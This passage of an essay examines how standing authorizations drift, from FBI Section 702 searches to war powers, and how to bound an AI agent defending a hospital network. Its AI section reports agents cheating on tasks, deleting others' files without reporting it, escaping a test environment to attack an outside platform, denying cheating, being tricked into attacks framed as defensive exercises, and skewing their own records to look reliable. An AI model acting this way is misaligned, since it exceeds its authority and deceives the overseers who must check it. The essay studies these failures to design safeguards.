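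In 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and made staff write out their justification instead of picking one from a drop-down menu. In April 2024 Congress put many of these reforms into law. It also required approval before nearly every search about an American and an audit of each one afterwards.

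| Year to November | FBI searches about Americans | Audited searches that broke the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (in the year from April 2024) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The last search figure comes from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). One investigation of foreign cyberattacks greatly inflated the 2021 total, but the decline is still very large. The court saw the new default as the only apparent explanation for the first steep drop, so changing that one setting seems to have prevented more searches than years of training had.

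In the year after the 2024 law passed, auditors found 127 improper searches among about 9,089, or 1.4 percent. Of these, 68 broke the legal standard itself, including 37 with typing errors. Most of the others lacked a required approval.

These figures cover only searches the FBI's system recorded as about Americans. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter that let staff pick out messages between a target and a particular person. They concluded that each use was legally a new search, but the system had kept no record of these searches. The lawyers thought most of them would have met the legal standard, because they only narrowed earlier searches. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, describes the filter as a systemic violation of the 2024 law.

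The same law also broadened the wording of the authorization. Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, writes that it let the government demand help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". Critics also argue that searching the collected data for Americans' communications departs from a law aimed at foreigners. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reports that a federal district court held in that case that such searches require a warrant. Defenders argue in CSIS's *Section 702* that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

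### What happened when Section 702 expired

The surveillance law was due to expire in April 2026. After a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal both failed, Congress extended it to April 30 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). The House passed a second extension, to June 12, by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). By then, CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called such extensions "a regular ritual". But another House vote failed in June, and the law lapsed for the first time.

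The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The court had approved another year on March 17, so collection can run until March 17, 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If a president issued one, Section 702's expiry could lead to surveillance with fewer checks than the court review and audits the law provided.

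The program's record was only one reason for the lapse. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a housing agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. In mid-November, Congress had not yet decided whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill.

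### Which remedies have worked

Sunset clauses work best when the people who must renew a power are not the ones who use it. Presidents renew their own emergencies, so the expiry dates have become a formality. The SEC, by contrast, made US exchanges improve their testing plans before making the market-wide circuit breaker permanent. Lawmakers also need evidence to make a good decision when a power comes up for renewal. Congress renewed Section 702 without substantive change in 2012, when audits had found little wrong, and added restrictions in 2018 and 2024, after audits had found many problems.

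A limit on use is weaker when people can dispute what counts toward it or when some uses aren't counted. A US exchange's computer can easily tell whether a 7 percent halt has already happened that day. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a 60-day limit on "hostilities" that Congress has not authorized, but the meaning of "hostilities" is open to argument. When the bombing of Libya passed 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration said that the bombing did not amount to hostilities. The FBI first required a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, a limit that was easy to apply but did not cover smaller batches. In 2023 the FBI extended the requirement to every batch. Auditors have since found only two batch searches that broke the legal standard, compared with tens of thousands from 2019 to 2021.

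Independent audits have the strongest evidence behind them. Justice Department auditors exposed the FBI's improper searches, and the court used their findings to demand reforms. But auditing every search was practical only because the volume had fallen from about 57,000 a week in 2021 to about 175 a week, or 9,000 a year. A low rate of improper searches is also not enough to show that audits are working, because the FBI could miss an attack if staff avoid useful searches. This effect is harder to measure. Some officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline might be discouraging such searches, although none of the staff interviewed admitted to holding back.

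The safeguards can also weaken. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and lost its senior leadership post in 2025. Under the 2024 law as passed, the Justice Department's duty to audit every search was to end by April 20, 2026. Unless the stopgap extensions changed that date, the duty ended almost a year before the surveillance must stop.

Reviewing every activation works for responses that are rare. The two trading halts of October 1997 led to new thresholds within six months. The new thresholds then went 12 years without triggering, so no halt prompted anyone to question them before the Flash Crash. The exchanges' current rule covers this gap by also requiring a review when the market falls 5 percent without a halt. Presidents' regular reports to Congress on military operations have had less effect, because Congress does not have to act on them. For a response that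 runs thousands of times a day, a person could review a random sample and every case that draws a complaint.

Numerical triggers are hard to reinterpret, because a 6 percent fall can't be read as 7 percent. The FBI's standard, "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, was vague enough for the bureau to adopt a reading that the court found "unreasonably lenient". Commanders have the same latitude in interpreting "hostile intent". But numbers become outdated when conditions change, so they need an expiry date or a regular check. Where no number fits, a list of named targets can also limit reinterpretation. If Congress had named the groups it meant in 2001, adding al-Shabaab would have required an amendment.

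### Telling adaptation from drift

Some widening is legitimate, because no one who writes an authorization can foresee every case. If the 2001 law had covered al-Qaeda only under that name, the group could have escaped the law by changing its name. Countries have long treated an enemy's allies as enemies once they join the fighting, and in December 2011 Congress used the phrase "associated forces" in a law on detention. The helicopter crews in Iraq also had good reasons for flying early, and a commander who had known could have changed the fighter pilots' instructions to match.

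One way to tell the two apart is to write out the authorization as people now apply it, submit it to whoever had the right to grant the original, and treat silence as refusal. The 2012 market thresholds pass this test because the exchanges had to propose them and the SEC had to approve them. The war against the Islamic State fails it because Congress received a request and never answered. Defenders point out that Congress kept paying for the campaign, but a vote for a large defense budget is weak evidence of consent to one war it funds.

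Once people find drift, they can turn it into adaptation, as they did with the FBI's filter. Justice Department lawyers had the filter switched off in early 2025, and the FBI rebuilt it to record each use as a search. The lawyers then approved its return and informed the court. But the court again raised concerns about filtering tools in March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

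Passing the test shows only that the right people approved a change, and they can still approve a bad one. Treating silence as refusal can also be dangerous when a new threat appears and the grantor is slow to decide. A provisional extension would help. It could cover a newly identified group for 30 days, for example, then lapse unless the grantor votes for it. A 2018 Senate bill by Bob Corker and Tim Kaine would have done nearly the reverse, letting the president add groups to a list and keeping them there unless Congress passed a law to remove them, which a president could veto.

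## What changes when an AI system decides whether the trigger has been met

Numerical triggers are hard to reinterpret, but they miss attacks that nobody anticipated. An AI system may recognize some of those attacks if the people who authorize it let it decide what counts as an attack. What the system is allowed to do then depends on its own judgment, which can change even if nobody amends the authorization's wording.

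### Three ways to defend a hospital

Suppose that at 3 a.m. an attacker's AI agent logs in to a hospital's network with a technician's stolen password. It encrypts the files on one ward computer so that staff can't read them, then takes over another computer every 30 seconds. The analyst on call needs ten minutes to wake up, read the logs and decide, and by then the attack has reached 20 more computers. The head of security has therefore authorized an automatic response that cuts infected computers off from the network. This authorization leaves open how the defense should recognize an infected computer.

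A fixed rule could isolate any computer that changes more than 300 files in a minute. The head of security has then decided everything except whether a particular computer passes that number. But the attacking agent can learn by experiment that fast encryption fails, then slow down to 250 files a minute.

A trained classifier, a program that has learned from records of past attacks and ordinary activity, could catch the slower attack. It gives each computer a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital could isolate any computer that scores above 0.9. If a technician's account starts encrypting files at night and contacts 20 other computers, the unusual combination could produce a high score even if no single count is high. The head of security chooses the training records and the threshold, and can measure the classifier's errors on past cases. But nobody has decided which combinations amount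 to an attack, and it may be hard to explain why one computer scored 0.91 and another 0.89.

The hospital could instead give an AI agent a written mandate, such as "Stop attacks on the network without interrupting patient care." Suppose the attacker encrypts nothing and uses the hospital's own maintenance software to change the dose limits on infusion pumps. Technicians send the same commands every week, so a file count would miss the attack and a classifier trained on past attacks probably would too. The agent could check the staff calendar, see that the technician who owns the account is on leave, and conclude that somebody else is using it. The mandate is a standard in Kaplow's terms, because it leaves the agent to decide what an attack is, which evidence matters and how much disruption the hospital would accept.

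| | Fixed rule | Classifier | Agent with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | The exact condition | The training records and the threshold | The purpose, in words |
| What the machine decides | Whether the count has passed 300 | Which patterns look like an attack | What an attack is and what the purpose requires |
| Attacks it can catch | Those that change files quickly | Those that resemble past attacks | Possibly new kinds as well |
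| How people can check it beforehand | Read it | Measure its errors on past cases | Run simulations, which can't include attacks nobody has thought of |

The wider coverage is not guaranteed. In Canale's simulated company, even the best system missed most attacks of the types held back during tuning.

An attacker can also try to mislead an agent with false messages, which would not work on a simple file counter. Burak Oktenli's 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, describes an intrusion disclosed in November 2025. Attackers linked to a state got an AI model to carry out most of the work against roughly thirty organizations by presenting it as an authorized defensive exercise. The hospital's attacker could similarly try to deceive the defending agent with a forged notice that the changes to the pumps are a scheduled test.

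### The delegation envelope in probabilities

Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope confines an agent to actions that pass four tests, on meaning, evidence, method and authority. An agent that works from logs and written policies can seldom be certain of all four, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version with probabilities. The agent may take an action *a* on its own if

Pr[meaning(*a*) and evidence(*a*) and method(*a*) and authority(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

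The left side is the probability, given what the system knows, that the action passes all four tests. *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is the probability required at that severity. α must not decrease as severity increases.

Suppose a hospital's agent is deciding whether to isolate a ward computer. Isolation passes the test of meaning if an attacker controls the computer, because the hospital asked the agent only to stop attacks. It passes the test of evidence if the logs are current and the attacker has not altered them, and the test of method if the agent has followed the required steps, such as confirming that staff can reconnect the computer. It passes the test of authority if the hospital has given the agent power to isolate ward computers. If the agent estimates the probabilities of passing these tests at 94, 98, 99 and 100 percent, each time assuming that the action has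 passed the earlier tests, the probability of passing all four is 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 1, or about 91 percent.

The table uses invented requirements and, for simplicity, the same 91 percent for every action within the agent's powers.

| Action | Required probability | Agent's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for an hour | 50% | 91% | The agent acts |
| Isolate a ward computer | 90% | 91% | The agent acts |
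| Isolate the server that controls the pumps | 99% | 91% | The agent asks the analyst |
| Delete the attacker's files | 99% | 0% | The agent may not act |

The hospital never gave the agent the power to delete anything, so the overall probability that a deletion is authorized is zero, however sure the agent is about the attack. This protection depends on how authority is checked. If ordinary software compares the action with a list of permitted ones, the probability stays at zero. If the agent works out its own powers by reading policies and emails, a forged message from the head of security might raise it to 95 percent.

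Designers also have to apply the requirement to all four tests together. If an action has a 95 percent chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all four is about 81 percent if the failures are independent, and can be as low as 80 percent if they are not. A system that applied a 90 percent requirement to each test separately would allow that action.

The right confidence requirement depends on more than severity. Under the error-cost formula, requiring 99 percent makes sense if wrongly isolating the pump server does 99 times as much harm as a correct isolation prevents. That is unlikely when an attacker is about to change the doses for a whole ward, and waiting for near-certainty could kill patients. The hospital could set a lower requirement for attacks on medical equipment. But if the agent judges which attacks qualify, overestimating the danger would let it act on weaker evidence.

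A deeper problem is that the formula relies on the agent's own probabilities. When the agent reports 91 percent, it should be right about 91 times in 100. Dykstra warns that the confidence AI systems express is only weakly related to their reliability, whereas people tend to say when they don't know and ask for help. If the agent were right only 75 times in 100, a quarter of those isolations would be mistakes, although the hospital had meant to allow at most a tenth.

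The hospital can check the agent's estimates against past cases, but verifying that they meet a high requirement takes many cases. It would take about 300 correct decisions in a row to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. Few hospitals will ever see 300 serious attacks. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of, and a real attacker will look for cases that the agent gets wrong. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be inaccurate or open to gaming.

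They do suggest a useful test. Before signing, the hospital could reword the mandate without changing its meaning and see whether the permitted actions change. Suppose the original wording permits ten actions in a set of simulated cases, and the new wording also permits ten, but only eight are the same. The two versions disagree about 4 of the 12 actions that at least one of them permits, so the stability of the envelope is 1 − 4/12, or 67 percent. With stability that low, the head of security would not really know what the signature authorized.

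### Whether agents keep to what they were authorized to do

All this assumes that the agent tries to follow its mandate. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's measures is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models.

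Cheating in these tests includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A defensive agent that behaved the same way might delete logs that investigators need.

An AI model's behavior can evidently change a good deal between versions, for better or worse. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times it reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this second problem "scope authorization", and a standing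 authorization depends on the system getting it right. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan lists.

Telling an agent what it may not do reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks that involved breaking into computer systems, under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. MIRI's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports that agents sometimes break such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning. AI systems are also getting harder to monitor, according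 to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

None of these tests measured agents defending a real network. Gray Swan's scenarios are everyday tasks, and its margins of error are wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In Kouremetis's tasks, the agents were attackers looking for a hidden answer, which gives them an incentive to find it by other means. A defensive agent has no hidden answer to find, but it can cheat on whatever measure its owner uses. For example, if the hospital counts closed alerts, the agent can close them without investigating.

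AI systems may also behave worse in a real defense than in the tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that hardly ever cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, and recognizing a new kind of attack is hard. In the experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. So a hospital whose agents share a record can't rely on scores for agents working alone.

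An AI agent can follow its rules and still have poor judgment. The models in Barnes's simulated intrusions used only the tools they were permitted to use, yet often acted against harmless targets. So although a low cheating rate is a reason to consider a model for defensive work, it provides no estimate of how often the model would isolate the wrong computer.

### Enforcing the mandate while the system runs

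Oktenli describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He argues that US policy requires human judgment over the use of force but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. He and others propose to build the limits into the system instead of leaving them in a document.

The most important proposal is a simple, separate mechanism that enforces the bounds. In the hospital, the agent would not control the network directly. It would send requests to an ordinary program that holds the only working passwords and carries out only the actions on its list. Deceiving the agent does not deceive this program, because the program does not read messages or weigh arguments. Thaman's results support the approach. Simple changes that closed loopholes in the test environment cut cheating from about 6.5 percent of cases to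 0.8 percent, without making the models less successful at their tasks.

Such a program can enforce only what it can measure. It can block file deletions, but it can't verify that a ward computer is infected. It also has to add up requests, because isolating one of a ward's 12 computers may be acceptable, but isolating all 12 would leave nurses without records. To handle this, Armesto and Kolb add a condition on whole sequences of actions, which the hospital could write as a limit of three isolated computers per ward. Finally, the program has to work even if the agent tries to get around it. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A hospital's agent could similarly bypass the program if it found an administrator's password in an old file.

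A second safeguard is to check authority at the moment of action, because a permission valid at midnight may not be valid at 3 a.m. Someone may have revoked it, or a patient may now depend on the computer. Oktenli would make the system pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization does not arrive before the pause ends. This works well for a missile strike but less well for defense, because the attack continues during the pause and the hospital loses two more computers a minute. Oktenli partly addresses this by letting the system take low-stakes, reversible actions without asking. The hospital's agent could isolate ward computers around the pump server while it waits for permission to isolate the server itself. If nobody answers, the server stays exposed, and the head of security must accept that risk when approving the arrangement.

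Investigators also need logs that connect each act to a named person. The enforcing program should write them, since the agent's own account may be false. When the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A useful log entry would record the action, the evidence available at the time, the versions of the model and the mandate, and the person who approved that mandate.

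A name in a log does not prove that the named person had the right to give permission. Suppose an outside contractor runs the hospital's network. The contractor's software can restrict the agent to ward computers, but only the contract with the hospital determines whether the contractor may isolate them at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any limits an organization writes for its own agents. It proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person and checking machine-readable legal terms whenever the agent acts. That would help when agents from several organizations operate on the same network. But registration can't make the registered person competent, and an employee who has no power to change the agent's limits could be blamed for them.

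The mandate should name the version of the model that the hospital tested, and expire automatically when the supplier replaces that version as well as on a set date. Wei and Shu (2026) warn in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a supplier can update a model after its user has approved it, which may change the errors it makes and what it will and won't do. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been such an update. A lapse during an attack would be dangerous, so the hospital needs a fallback. The fixed rule of 300 files a minute would do because it does not depend on the model, although it catches fewer attacks.

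The remaining safeguard is that the AI may not amend its own mandate. Direct edits are easy to prevent by storing the text where the agent has no permission to write. Indirect changes are harder to prevent. If the agent maintains the list of computers exempt from isolation, it can widen or narrow its own powers by changing that list. If it marks every computer it isolates as a confirmed attack, and engineers use those records to train the next version, that version will learn to treat its false alarms as attacks. The same records would make the agent look almost perfect when the head of security decides whether to renew the mandate. To avoid this, people have to establish independently what happened in at least a sample of cases, including some where the agent did nothing.

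### Judgments that nobody can specify in advance

Even with better enforcement, one could object that the head of security has handed over the right to decide on responses rather than authorizing them in advance. The hospital wants an agent because it may recognize attacks that nobody could describe beforehand. If the head of security could describe them, a rule would be enough. Nobody can therefore say in advance what the agent will treat as an attack, but the argument for legitimacy requires an approved rule to settle what happens in each case it covers.

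Military rules of engagement already authorize officers to judge hostile intent, which nobody can fully specify either, but Dykstra explains why the comparison with an AI system is weaker than it seems. A person who approves a change can be questioned and punished, works at a speed that reviewers can follow, and is harder for outsiders to steer than an agent that reads documents they have planted. An officer's misjudgment also usually affects one ship, while the same model may make the same mistakes at every hospital that uses it.

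A better reply separates recognizing an attack from responding to it, because existing responses often work against new attacks. The change to the infusion pumps was hard to recognize as an attack, but suspending the technician's account for 15 minutes would stop it and would do little harm if the agent was wrong. The head of security can approve a short list of such responses and limit how often the agent uses them. As with Ghanem's action envelope, the head of security then accepts the worst that the agent can do, without having to foresee what it will regard as an attack. The agent can still use its judgment to recognize attacks, where that judgment is most useful.

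The reply fails when the worst use of a permitted response is intolerable, as it would be for an agent that could fire missiles or shut down a whole hospital. Wei and Shu argue that a model's output should never directly trigger lethal, coercive or strategically important action. They would have state-owned software check the output and authorized people decide what to do with it. For weapons, this rule would forbid AI judgment in exactly the cases where the timing inequality shows that asking a person is useless. It could still allow automatic fire, since a Phalanx gun uses fixed criteria rather than a model's interpretation of a mandate, but a defense limited to fixed criteria would miss some new kinds of attack.

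That downside is smaller if people can make the dangerous response unnecessary. The hospital would need to shut down its pump server at machine speed only if the pumps carried out every command they received. If a pump accepts a new dose limit only after a nurse confirms it at the bedside, the attacker's command has no effect during the ten minutes the analyst needs.
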